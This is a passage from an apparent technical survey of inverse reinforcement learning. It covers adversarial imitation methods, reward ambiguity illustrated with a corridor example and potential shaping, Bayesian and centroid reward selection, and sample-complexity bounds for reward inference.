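Reusing old rollouts has the clearest measured benefit. Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm, which does this, needed about a tenth as many interactions with the environment on average. But AIRL's discriminator includes the current policy's probability for each action, which fits poorly with data from older policies. Orsini and colleagues found that this term significantly hurt performance, mainly when they combined it with a policy method that learns from old rollouts. They note that the term was meant to recover rewards, not to speed up imitation. Someone who wants AIRL's reward may therefore have to give up some of the efficiency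 gained from old rollouts.

Starting with a cloned policy doesn't speed up learning considerably, because the discriminator and the value network start out random and their early signals quickly ruin the policy. Ho and Ermon had expected a considerable speedup.

The result for adding demonstrations is more surprising, given the large gains Wu and Choudhury reported from a similar change to maximum entropy IRL. Orsini and colleagues suspect that an overfitted discriminator rewards the demonstrator's actions too highly. They also note that extra demonstrations help most when rewards are rare, while a discriminator supplies a reward at every step. The methods and settings differ, so the two results don't strictly conflict.

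The study also casts doubt on some apparent successes. GAIL's always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives on tasks where longer episodes are associated with better behaviour, but this advantage disappeared with the correction for episode length. Orsini and colleagues conclude that much of the learning had come from the bias towards long episodes rather than from imitation.

They also had human demonstrations for two of the hand tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. Learning from these required smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and stronger regularization. GAIL's reward formula worked best with human demonstrations, while AIRL's worked best with demonstrations from trained policies. Two tasks are too few to establish a general rule. But most studies, including the video-game experiments, use only demonstrations from trained policies, so their results may overstate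 how well the methods work with human demonstrations.

This tuning requires a way to score each agent, and Orsini and colleagues used the environment's true reward. They estimate that trying about 13 random configurations gives an even chance of finding one in the top 5%, but someone using IRL because the reward is unknown has no such score for choosing among the 13.

### Learning from pixels in 2025 and 2026

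Recent work still treats instability as an open problem. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation from recordings without action labels, including video, reports that discriminators often train unstably and need careful tuning. It also argues that reducing a whole image to one number discards most of the information in the demonstration. Newer methods give each patch of the image a separate reward, or compress the video into a short code and use that code for imitation. Another method replaces the discriminator with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and reportedly produces a steadier reward and better policies.

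The compressed code is the same basic idea that guided cost learning used for the almonds in 2016. These results suggest that adversarial imitation from images can work once another method has found a good description of the scene. They are weaker evidence that a discriminator can find that description by itself from a few demonstrations. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) argues that adversarial training depends heavily on how well the demonstrations cover the task, and that the usual effort to use fewer demonstrations makes this problem worse.

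Other researchers have focused on the formula that converts the discriminator's output into a reward. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) identifies GAIL's formula as a source of unstable learning. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that most earlier work tried to stabilise the discriminator instead, and uses a language model to search for better formulas. For text, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps large stores of old samples, updates the discriminator several times per policy update, and caps extreme rewards.

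Stable training can still produce a poor policy, however. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) tested GAIL on a table-top game in which a player moves a peg to strike a ball. The policy played badly even though training looked healthy. The discriminator was right 55 to 60% of the time, and its loss settled at about 0.68, close to the 0.69 of a discriminator that always outputs 0.5. Perfect imitation would produce a loss near 0.69, but so would a discriminator that misses the important differences between the policy's behavior and the expert's.

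In this case, the discriminator had learned that good players keep the peg close to the ball, and its score fell steadily as the distance grew. But a policy can stay close to the ball without ever playing a useful shot. The discriminator saw only one moment at a time, so it had no record of how the play had developed. The paper suggests giving it a history of observations and using what it has learned as a hint for writing a reward by hand.

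## Reward ambiguity: many rewards explain the same behaviour

An algorithm can train stably, copy the demonstrator perfectly and still learn the wrong reward, because behaviour is usually consistent with more than one reward. The feasible set is the set of all rewards that make the demonstrated policy optimal in a given environment. More demonstrations help an algorithm estimate the demonstrator's policy, but once it knows the policy, further demonstrations of it can't shrink the feasible set.

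A robot in a small network of corridors shows how large this set can be. From the start, S, the robot can turn left to M, which leads to G, or right to N, which leads to X. Reaching G gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the left route is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the right route is worth 0, so a good demonstrator turns left.

An observer who knows the layout has to find four numbers, which are the rewards for entering M, G, N and X. The left turn supplies only one condition:

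r(M) + 0.9 r(G) ≥ r(N) + 0.9 r(X).

If each reward can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, exactly half of all possible combinations satisfy this condition.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates ambiguity about how to write a reward down from ambiguity about what the agent wants. If every state has the same reward, every policy is optimal, so no observation can rule that reward out. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

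Amin and Singh regard these differences as superficial, and they are in their setting, where the agent acts forever. But if an action can end the episode, adding a constant to the reward can change which behaviour is optimal, because a large enough penalty per step gives the agent a reason to end the episode early.

States the demonstrator never visits are a more serious source of ambiguity. Suppose N had a second exit, to Y. The demonstrator never goes to N, so nobody can tell whether it would prefer X or Y from there. If entering M and N gives no reward, the observer knows only that neither X nor Y is worth more than G. Gleave and Toyer note that many differences between feasible rewards matter only in unobserved states.

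Potential shaping is harder to spot. It adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward of each step, where Φ is any function of the state. If Φ is 2 at N and 0 elsewhere, entering N adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the reward and leaving N subtracts 2. The subtraction comes one step later and is discounted, so the right route is still worth 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0. The left route is still worth 0.9, so an imitator that learns the shaped reward turns left, as the demonstrator does.

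Suppose a change to the building makes episodes end at N. Under the shaped reward, turning right is worth 1.8 and turning left is worth 0.9, so the robot goes to N, which is truly worth 0.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every MDP, and Gleave and Toyer accordingly list it among the differences that one can ignore. That guarantee fails here because the episode ends before the robot receives the later shaping rewards. If the robot stayed at N forever, each further step would add 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, and the discounted sum of these rewards would be −1.8, which cancels the bonus for entering. An engineer who had added the shaping by hand could fix this by setting Φ to 0 wherever an episode ends. But a learned reward is only a table or a network, and nobody can apply this fix without knowing which part of it is shaping.

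Storing the reward by action causes a similar problem. Turning right at S would then have a reward of 1.8, even if it led somewhere else.

Ambiguity can therefore harm a learner that has to reuse the reward elsewhere, but not one that only has to imitate behaviour in the same environment. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites the same concern in economics, Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that changing a policy changes the decision rules of the people subject to it, so a model fitted to their old behaviour can mispredict the new.

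### What a demonstrator's mistakes reveal

A demonstrator that always turns left shows that left is better than right, but not by how much. If the demonstrator sometimes turns right, an observer can also estimate the size of the gap. For example, under the soft Bellman recursion from maximum entropy IRL, a gap of 0.9 between the two routes makes the demonstrator turn left 71% of the time, and an observer who sees enough trips can infer the gap from that frequency. Doubling the reward would raise the frequency to 86%, so the scale of the reward is no longer ambiguous, as long as the observer knows how random the demonstrator's choices are.

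Cao and colleagues prove exactly what remains unknown. Let λ be the weight on entropy in the demonstrator's objective (1 in the example). For any function v of the state, the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

produces the observed policy π, and no other rewards do. The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −v, so behaviour of this kind fixes the reward up to shaping. The function v is also the value function that goes with that reward. The underlying difficulty is that a Q-value mixes the immediate reward with the value of the future, and the policy alone can't separate them.

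Counting the unknowns also shows that many rewards explain the same behaviour. With n states and k actions in each, the reward has nk numbers. The action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free. With 1,000 states, 1,000 numbers remain undetermined even with unlimited data.

### Changing the discount factor or the deadline

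An observer can separate immediate rewards from future ones by watching behaviour when the future counts for less. Suppose a second demonstrator has the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5. The true reward makes the left route worth 0.5, so this demonstrator turns left 62% of the time. Under the shaped reward, the right route would be worth 1.8 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.8, and the predicted rate of left turns would be 43%. Because the predictions differ, the two rewards are no longer in the same feasible set.

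Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sets of transition probabilities, are enough to identify the reward up to a constant if the two environments differ in the right way, which roughly means that the actions must have sufficiently varied effects. The corridors don't meet this condition, because M and N offer no choices. The two demonstrators' behaviour shows that G is worth 1 more than X and that entering M is worth the same as entering N, but not whether M and N share a bonus.

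The two environments must also differ enough to limit the effect of measurement error. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.02 in the measured difference between the two demonstrators' preferences becomes an error of 0.02/0.4 = 0.05 in the estimated difference between G and X. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it becomes an error of 0.02/0.01 = 2, twice the difference being estimated.

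Like a second discount factor, a deadline can help distinguish rewards that otherwise explain the same behaviour. If the robot has only one step left, it chooses between M and N on their immediate rewards alone. Under the true reward it is indifferent, while under the shaped reward it goes right 86% of the time. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea. According to Cao and colleagues, the paper covers deterministic environments where the reward function is the same at every step and there is no further reward after the deadline.

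Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions and to any known final reward. In deterministic environments, the result holds if the agent can wait in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, with a deadline at least d + 1 steps away. The reward can remain ambiguous if the agent must alternate between two groups of states, because adding c to the rewards in one group and subtracting c/γ from those in the other does not change any decision.

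### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh let the observer design the environments. With 100 states, the first environment groups the states into pairs and lets the agent either stay in a state or move to its partner, which makes 50 comparisons at once. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state after about seven environments, and seven more find the worst. Then, in each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds seven times locates every state's reward to within 1% of the range between the best and worst. That makes about 21 environments, and the number grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

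Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to expect this much control. In their experiments, the observer could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid, where one state had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. They tried 100 random mazes one at a time, with several settings of a standard IRL method. Even the best combination of maze and settings gave a reward estimate that was off by more than 5 in its worst state. Watching the same agent in several mazes helps because each maze tests a different trade-off. An agent that always walks to x might also like a nearby state y, and a maze in which x is 11 steps away and y only 4 can show how much.

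Most research does not collect such data. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) observes that earlier studies with several environments still aimed to mimic behaviour in those environments, not to generalise to new tasks. Asking the demonstrator to compare outcomes directly can also avoid the ambiguity, though Gleave and Toyer point out that it takes more mental effort.

### Restricting the reward to states

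Fu and colleagues designed AIRL, an adversarial method, to remove shaping without a second environment. AIRL splits its learned function into a reward g(s), which depends only on the state, and a separate term γh(s′) − h(s), which can absorb any shaping. They prove that, under the maximum entropy model, g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and all states are linked. Two states are linked if both can be reached in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

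The corridors fail the last condition, because only M and N are linked. A reward of 1.8 for N and −2 for X depends only on the state, so the restriction doesn't exclude it.

Suppose the robot could also wait at S, M or N. S would then lead to S, M or N, M to M or G, and N to N or X, so all the states would be linked. Shaping with Φ(N) = 2 would give a reward of 1.8 for entering N from S but −0.2 for waiting there. A reward that depends only on the state cannot take both values at N. If the reward at N were always 1.8, the robot would wait there indefinitely, which the demonstrator does not do.

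These conditions exclude many realistic problems. A driver's dislike of hard braking depends on the action, and traffic is not deterministic. The theorem also assumes that training has recovered the demonstrator's policy exactly. When Fu and colleagues tested transfer to a simulated four-legged robot with disabled legs, a policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored about 41% as high as one trained on the true reward.

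### Picking one reward from the feasible set

Without a second environment or a restricted reward class, an algorithm needs a rule for choosing among the feasible rewards. Ng and Russell's original rule maximises the margin between the demonstrated action and the next best one, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards. In the corridors, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a penalty of 0.95 per unit, the rule assigns a reward of 1 to entering M, −1 to entering N and 0 to G and X. Because of discounting, each unit of reward at G adds only 0.9 to the margin, which is less than the penalty. The inferred reward therefore implies that the robot was trying to reach M.

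Maximum entropy IRL picks a single distribution over behaviour, but many rewards can produce that distribution. The algorithm's starting point determines which of them it returns. If it starts from zero and follows the gradient, it stops at about 0.25 for M, 0.22 for G, −0.25 for N and −0.22 for X. These are the smallest rewards that reproduce the 71% exactly.

In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call methods that pick an arbitrary feasible reward "best-case", because they work if the choice happens to be right. A worst-case method instead minimises the policy's largest possible shortfall over all feasible rewards within some bounds. This can be overly cautious and is generally hard to compute.

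Lazzati and Metelli prefer to average. Total reward is linear in the reward function, so the policy with the smallest average shortfall over a set of rewards is simply the best policy for their average, or centroid. For a soft-optimal demonstrator that visits every state, they prove that the centroid of a suitably bounded part of the feasible set is, up to scale and an added constant,

r(s, a) = log π(a | s).

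This is unsurprising given Cao and colleagues' formula, because positive and negative choices of v cancel in the average and leave only the first term. For a deterministic demonstrator, the centroid in visited states is even simpler and assigns a reward of 1 to the demonstrated action and 0 to any other. An algorithm can estimate either centroid from demonstrations alone, with no inner loop.

The bounds on the set affect the average. In the earlier example, two of the three routes from A to B share a first leg. If each route's total reward comes from the same uniform distribution, each route is equally likely to be the best, so two thirds of the rewards favour the shared leg. Lazzati and Metelli call this kind of prior biased because it makes some policies more likely than others before any data arrives. Their own bounds give every deterministic policy equal weight, so half of the weight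 falls on the shared leg. It isn't obvious that treating policies equally is more neutral than treating routes equally. Lazzati and Metelli also show that the equal weighting may not hold in a new environment, where the reward has to work.

A bigger concern is how the centroid makes the agent behave. In the corridors, it assigns a reward of −0.34 for turning left, −1.24 for turning right and zero afterwards, so the reward no longer depends on G. The table shows how well the different rewards work after two changes to the corridors.

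| Reward | Original corridors | Episodes end at N | G and X swap places |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | Left | Left | Right |
| Shaped, with Φ(N) = 2 | Left | Right (wrong) | Right |
| Margin rule with penalty | Left | Left | Left (wrong) |
| Maximum entropy, starting from zero | Left | Left | Left, narrowly (wrong) |
| Centroid | Left | Left | Left (wrong) |

All five rewards produce the same behaviour in the original corridors. The shaped reward also works after the swap because the robot still collects all of it. The three selection rules fail after the swap because the demonstrations didn't show whether the robot's goal was M or G, and each rule assigns at least part of the reward to M or the left turn.

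Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency. Their demonstrator walks right for a few cells of a 10-by-10 grid and then stops. In the new grid, the arrow actions are reversed, so "right" moves the agent left. The centroid policy largely repeats the demonstrator's actions, much like a policy designed to copy how often the demonstrator took each action in each cell. Repeating them makes sense if the demonstrator was rewarded for the actions themselves, but not if it was rewarded for reaching a place. The simulations compare behaviour and don't measure how well the policy does under a true reward, so they don't show whether averaging transfers better than the alternatives.

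### Keeping all the candidates

Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to every candidate reward instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior probability for each reward and multiplies it by the probability of the demonstrations under that reward to get a posterior distribution.

In the freeway-merging example, the driver's behaviour at two ramps implied that she would give up between 600 and 1,200 seconds to avoid a collision. With a uniform prior and a driver who never errs, the posterior is uniform over that range. At the third ramp, she should brake only if she would give up more than 900 seconds, and the posterior probability of that is one half. The learner can't tell which action she would prefer, but its posterior represents that uncertainty. It could request another demonstration, or it could brake, because braking loses three seconds and holding speed is equivalent to losing four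 in the worst case.

The ambiguity remains in the posterior, because all feasible rewards that predict the same behaviour fit the data equally well. The prior sets their relative probabilities, and more demonstrations don't change them. Suppose each of the four corridor rewards has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true reward is then about 37 times as likely as the shaped one, regardless of the number of demonstrations. The smaller rewards that maximum entropy IRL found are about 1.5 times as likely as the true ones.

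### Why Bayesian IRL stayed small

Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007, using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). An MCMC algorithm repeatedly proposes a small change to the reward and accepts or rejects it, so that it samples each region of the reward space in proportion to its probability. The original method has to solve the forward problem for each proposed reward before accepting or rejecting it. For the earlier example of 1,000 states, 4 actions and 100 sweeps, one solution takes about 4 × 10⁸ operations, so 5,000 steps take about 2 × 10¹².

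Large environments also slow down MCMC, because a table of rewards has at least one unknown for every state, and exploring a space with many dimensions takes many more steps. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer wrote that Bayesian IRL had worked only in relatively simple environments, such as small, discrete MDPs, while maximum entropy methods had already been applied to simulated robots.

Two later methods avoid solving the forward problem repeatedly. ValueWalk (2024) samples Q-values instead of rewards and converts them to rewards with the inverse Bellman equation, as IQ-Learn does, but it still relies on MCMC. AVRIL (2021) replaces sampling with variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior by gradient descent. It scales better, but it learns only a single estimate of the Q-function, so it can't represent uncertainty about the best policy.

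### Q-based variational IRL

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) combine the two ideas in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (QVIRL). A neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the optimal Q-value of each state and action, plus a short code that determines how strongly any two Q-values are correlated. Together these define a joint normal distribution over the Q-values. Training balances making the demonstrated actions probable against keeping the implied rewards close to the prior.

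Each reward is calculated by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the Q-value, so its uncertainty depends heavily on the correlation between the errors in those two values. Suppose a Q-value has a mean of 10, the next state's value has a mean of 9, both have a standard deviation of 3, and γ is 0.9. The mean reward is 10 − 8.1 = 1.9. If the two errors were independent, the reward's standard deviation would be 4.0. With a correlation of 0.95, it is only 0.9, because most of the uncertainty cancels.

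The next state's value is the largest of several uncertain Q-values, and the maximum of normal variables isn't normal. Using the highest mean Q-value would underestimate the average maximum. For example, the larger of two independent normal Q-values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 averages 0.56. QVIRL uses an approximation from 1961 that combines the actions' Q-values one at a time and treats each intermediate maximum as normal.

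Bajgar and colleagues first tested the method on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each. Grids this small allow a comparison with ValueWalk, whose samples come from the true posterior. Bajgar and colleagues then tested the method on two Atari games, with 20 demonstrations for each game and screen images as input. In the table, a grid score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the optimal policy.

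| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Grid score | Pong | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75 | not run | not run |
| QVIRL | 90% | 71 | 19.7 | 701 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22 | −5.2 | 658 |
| IQ-Learn | no interval | not run | 20.0 | 740 |
| Behavioural cloning | no interval | not run | 19.1 | 597 |

The grid results are good evidence that the approximation works. QVIRL's 90% intervals contain the true reward 90% of the time, as they should, whereas AVRIL's are badly overconfident. QVIRL was less successful at producing cautious policies. Optimising for the worst 10% of cases raised the score in those cases only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, while the average score under the posterior fell from 106 to 90.

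QVIRL needed fewer demonstrations than the other methods to reach the demonstrator's level in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task with eight numbers in each state, and in a highway driving simulation. All the methods reached that level with 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and three in the driving task.

The uncertainty estimates can also guide the choice of demonstrations. In Lunar Lander, QVIRL learned much faster when it picked the starting states than when they were random, and in the grids its choices were nearly as good as ValueWalk's. Such queries provide information about unvisited states. But unless the reward class already excludes shaping, the ambiguity it causes remains, because all the demonstrations still come from one environment.

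Bajgar and colleagues call QVIRL the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels, which overcomes the limit Gleave and Toyer described. But the Atari games test the policy much more than the posterior over rewards. Behavioural cloning learns no reward but still scores 19.1 in Pong, where the maximum is 21. Bajgar and colleagues checked the reward intervals only in the grids, and they didn't test transfer to a changed game.

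The Atari prior also includes a good deal of human knowledge. Bajgar and colleagues specified by hand which actions are similar, and set different weights for image patches and motion in each game. Outside the grids, they also hand-set the weight of the prior relative to the demonstrations, so the width of the posterior is partly a design choice. Since data alone can't identify the correct reward among the feasible ones, these choices will matter most when someone reuses the reward in a new environment.

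## How much data and computation reward inference needs

Even unlimited demonstrations would not settle which reward is correct, and real algorithms have only a limited number. Reward inference has three separate requirements: demonstrations, exploration of the environment to learn its dynamics, and computation. For Google Maps, Barnes and colleagues had plenty of demonstrations and needed no exploration because they already had the map, but training took a lot of computation. Ren and colleagues' simulated robots learned from few demonstrations but needed many steps in the environment.

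Theorists study these requirements with bounds. An upper bound is a number of samples that is always enough for some algorithm, and a lower bound is the number every algorithm needs in the worst case. Both depend on the accuracy ε and the acceptable probability of failure δ.

### One odd junction in a million

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies how much data and computation it takes to estimate the feasible set, which contains every reward that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal. The paper assumes a linear MDP, in which each state-action pair has d known features, and rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an algorithm can use this structure to learn from a number of episodes that depends on d rather than on the number of states, S.

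Lazzati and colleagues study how much data is needed to estimate the feasible set, which contains every reward function that makes the demonstrator's behavior optimal. They prove that the number of demonstrator samples must grow at least in proportion to the number of states, even if the demonstrator never acts randomly and the learner can ask what it would do in any state.

The proof uses a very simple environment. Suppose a driver faces one of a million junctions, turns left or right, and the episode ends. The only feature is 1 for a left turn and 0 for a right turn, so a left turn earns an unknown reward θ and a right turn earns 0. If she would turn left at every junction, θ can be zero or any positive number. If she would turn right at just one of them, that choice implies θ is at most zero, while her other choices imply it is at least zero, so θ must be 0. To tell these two cases apart,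 the learner has to find the junction where she would turn right. After asking about 500,000 different junctions chosen at random, it still has a 50% chance of having missed it.

The result reflects the definition of the feasible set as much as it reflects IRL. Under that definition, one right turn in a million eliminates every informative reward, although most people would assume the driver had made a mistake. Lazzati and colleagues call the feasible set "unstable" for this reason.

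Assuming that similar states have similar features doesn't remove the dependence on S, because the demonstrator could still act differently in similar states. If we instead assume that the actions the demonstrator chooses in nearby states have similar features, one sample per neighbourhood is enough, but the neighbourhoods may have to be tiny.

The dependence on S disappears if the learner already knows the demonstrator's policy. It then only has to learn the dynamics, which takes at most on the order of H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes of exploration, ignoring logarithmic factors. Finding out what the demonstrator does in each state therefore takes more data than converting that behaviour into rewards. A cloned policy would not be a safe substitute, because the learner has to know exactly what the demonstrator does in almost every state.

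### Scoring one reward at a time

Lazzati and colleagues propose an easier question, which is how compatible a given reward is with the demonstrations. They measure this by the demonstrator's shortfall under that reward:

non-compatibility of r = best possible total reward under r − demonstrator's total reward under r.

Every reward in the feasible set scores zero, and a higher score means a worse fit. If the driver turns right at one junction in a million, θ = 1 is no longer feasible, but its score is only 0.000001 because she loses a reward of 1 in one episode out of a million. Missing that junction barely changes the score, so the learner no longer has to find it.

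Their algorithm, CATY-IRL (short for "CompATibility for IRL"), works in four steps:

1. It explores the environment once, without a reward.
2. Given a candidate reward, it estimates the demonstrator's total from the average features in the demonstrations.
3. It uses the exploration data to plan for the candidate reward and estimate the best possible total.
4. It subtracts the first total from the second and accepts the reward if the difference is below a chosen threshold.

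In a linear MDP, the second step needs at most on the order of H³d·log(1/δ)/ε² demonstrations, regardless of the number of states, because the algorithm only has to estimate d averages for each time step.

The bound on exploration is also independent of S, and has the same form as when the policy is known. But it omits a term that grows more slowly as ε shrinks, and that term can be much larger than the main one. With 10 steps, 20 features, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the main term is about 2 × 10⁸ episodes. The proof for the known-policy case, which uses the same exploration method, gives the omitted term as H⁶d^4.5·log⁴(1/δ)/ε, or about 10¹⁴ episodes. Upper bounds can be very loose, so the algorithm might need far fewer. Lazzati and colleagues report no experiments, and they concede that real problems often violate the linear assumptions.

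### Why the number of states enters twice

Without linear structure, Lazzati and colleagues prove that scoring arbitrary rewards takes at least on the order of

H³SA(S + log(1/δ)) / ε²

episodes of exploration, and that CATY-IRL matches this up to logarithmic factors. With δ = 0.05, log(1/δ) is about 3, so for large S the bound is nearly proportional to S². Doubling the number of states from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplies it by 3.99.

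If the algorithm only has to score one reward, specified in advance, the first S inside the brackets disappears, and doubling the number of states only doubles the bound. This is because evaluating an action under one reward requires only the average value of the next state, a single number, while evaluating it under any possible reward requires the probability of each of the S possible next states. With 10 steps, 1,000 states, 4 actions and ε = 0.5, the bounds are about 5 × 10⁷ episodes for one reward and 1.6 × 10¹⁰ for any reward, ignoring constants.

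Lazzati and colleagues show that reward-free exploration for ordinary reinforcement learning has the same lower bound. So the extra factor of S comes from not knowing the reward during exploration rather than from the demonstrations. CATY-IRL still has to plan for every candidate reward.

### What a good score leaves open

CATY-IRL doesn't propose rewards. Somebody has to supply the candidates, and a good score doesn't mean that a candidate is safe to optimise. Lazzati and colleagues illustrate the score with a diner who always chooses a muffin over cake or soup:

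| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Non-compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Nearly right | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Wrong about soup and cake | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Wrong about everything | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The second and third rewards have the same score because the demonstrations show only that the diner likes muffins. But an agent that optimises the second reward serves cake and loses 0.01 under the true reward, while one that optimises the third serves soup and loses 2.

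The score also depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying the last reward by 0.005 reduces its score from 2 to 0.01, and a reward of zero everywhere gets a perfect score. Scores are therefore comparable only between rewards on the same scale.

Choosing from the feasible set doesn't solve the problem either, since a feasible reward may have several optimal policies, and only one of them has to be the demonstrator's. Even if the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal one, reinforcement learning usually finds a slightly worse policy, which may behave quite differently. Demonstrations alone can guarantee good performance only if every near-optimal policy for the learned reward takes each action in each state about as often as the demonstrator does. A reward that meets this condition is useful for imitation, but the condition covers only the original environment.

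### Is it harder than ordinary reinforcement learning?

Zhao, Wang and Bai reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). They estimate what they call a reward mapping, a formula that generates all the feasible rewards, rather than choosing a single reward. Its inputs are a value for each state and a penalty for each action the demonstrator avoids. If the current state has a value of 5 and the next state a value of 3, the demonstrated action gets a reward of 2. An avoided action that leads to the same next state, with a penalty of 1, gets a reward of 1.

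Their first algorithm uses a fixed set of recorded episodes to learn the mapping. Where the data is sparse, it lowers the estimated reward by an amount that reflects the uncertainty. Suppose an unfamiliar shortcut is actually worth 0, but its estimated value is 5 because of a few lucky recordings. A planner using that estimate would take the shortcut. Subtracting at least 5 prevents this, and the planner loses little reward as long as the estimates are accurate along a good route.

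The algorithm needs at most on the order of H⁴SC·log N/ε² episodes for small ε, where S is the number of states. C is larger when the recordings poorly cover the relevant states and actions, and N measures how many different value functions the user wants to allow. Apart from log N, this resembles the amount of data that ordinary reinforcement learning needs when it learns from recordings, so Zhao and colleagues describe IRL as "not much harder than standard RL" in a certain sense. But log N can be roughly as large as S, so with 1,000 states, IRL could need a thousand times as much data.

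Zhao and colleagues' lower bound for recorded data is on the order of H²SC·min(S, A)/ε². It matches their upper bound, apart from horizon and logarithmic factors, when there are at least as many actions as states. Usually there are fewer. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, for example, the two bounds differ by a factor of 250 before counting the horizon. They also give an algorithm that explores for itself, and the number of actions replaces C in its bound. Both algorithms extend to new environments that are similar enough to the original. All of these results are for environments whose states can be listed in a table.

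The guarantee is that, for any choice of values and penalties, the estimated reward is close to the reward that the exact formula would give. Lazzati and colleagues point out that it therefore applies to the demonstrator's reward only if somebody already knows the right values and penalties. These can't be determined from the demonstrations, so a user with an accurate mapping still has to choose a reward from the feasible set.

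### Sharing data between demonstrators

Commuters in the same city use the same trains but may have different preferences, and no single commuter visits every station. If a line closes, a planner wants to know how each commuter will travel, including through stations they have never used. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) pool such data in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* without assuming that everyone has the same reward.

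The method uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of one action's probability to that of a reference action. It assumes that each person's log-odds are a weighted sum of k patterns that everyone shares. Suppose there is one pattern, and the log-odds of taking the train instead of the bus at the first station are 1 for Ana and 2 for Ben. If Ana's log-odds are 0.5 at a second station, which Ben has never visited, his should be twice that, or 1. He would then take the train there 73% of the time, compared with 62% for Ana.

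With more than one pattern, who visits each station also matters. If everyone who uses a station has the same mix of two patterns, more trips by those people can't separate the patterns there. Each station's visitors must vary along all k patterns, and each person must visit enough different stations to reveal their own weights. Tran and colleagues prove that under a precise version of this condition, the error in the log-odds shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the total number of observed decisions. They also show how this error affects the learned rewards and the policies' performance in a new environment.

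If the observations are spread evenly, the bound implies that the number needed for a given average error grows with the number of patterns times the number of states or demonstrators, whichever is larger. Estimating each demonstrator separately requires observations in proportion to the number of states times the number of demonstrators. With 1,000 states, 128 demonstrators and 4 patterns, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 4,000 for pooling and 128,000 for separate estimation. Pooling therefore reduces how many observations each person must supply, but the total still depends on the number of states. Pooling also can't detect one driver's exception at a junction if nobody with similar exceptions goes there.

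The theorem assumes known dynamics and a finite set of states. It also assumes that a certain weighted average of the rewards for the available actions is known in every state. This second assumption removes reward ambiguity by picking out a single reward, but that reward is correct only if the assumed averages are correct.

Pooling can reduce computation too. The practical algorithm calculates one reward for each of the k patterns and combines them using each demonstrator's weights, instead of solving a separate problem for each demonstrator. The theorem doesn't cover this shortcut, but Tran and colleagues found that it had little or no effect on accuracy in their tests. When they increased the number of demonstrators, N, from 8 to 128, computing time grew roughly as N^0.21, so 16 times as many demonstrators took about 1.8 times as long. The table compares the method with one that fits each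 demonstrator separately but calculates rewards in the same way. Correlations are between learned and true rewards in states that the demonstrator never visited.

| Environment (128 demonstrators) | Speed-up from pooling | Correlation, pooled | Correlation, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 13 times | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Navigation through four rooms | 6 times | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Recommender system | 4 times | 0.78 | 0.18 |

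Tran and colleagues also tested the explanation by selectively deleting data. Removing the demonstrators who were most informative about one pattern increased the error along that pattern more than removing the same amount of other data did. This is good evidence that the variety of data matters as well as the volume. But all the environments were synthetic, with rewards built from four hidden preferences, which suits a method that looks for a few shared patterns, and real commuters' preferences may be less orderly.

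### A reward hidden by cryptography

Even with plenty of demonstrations, an observer may be unable to infer the reward in a reasonable time. The exponential bound on policy search applied to a learner that had to find a reward by trial and error. A construction from cryptography shows that inferring the reward from passive observation can also be intractable, even when the demonstrator acts efficiently and the reward contains only one unknown bit, α.

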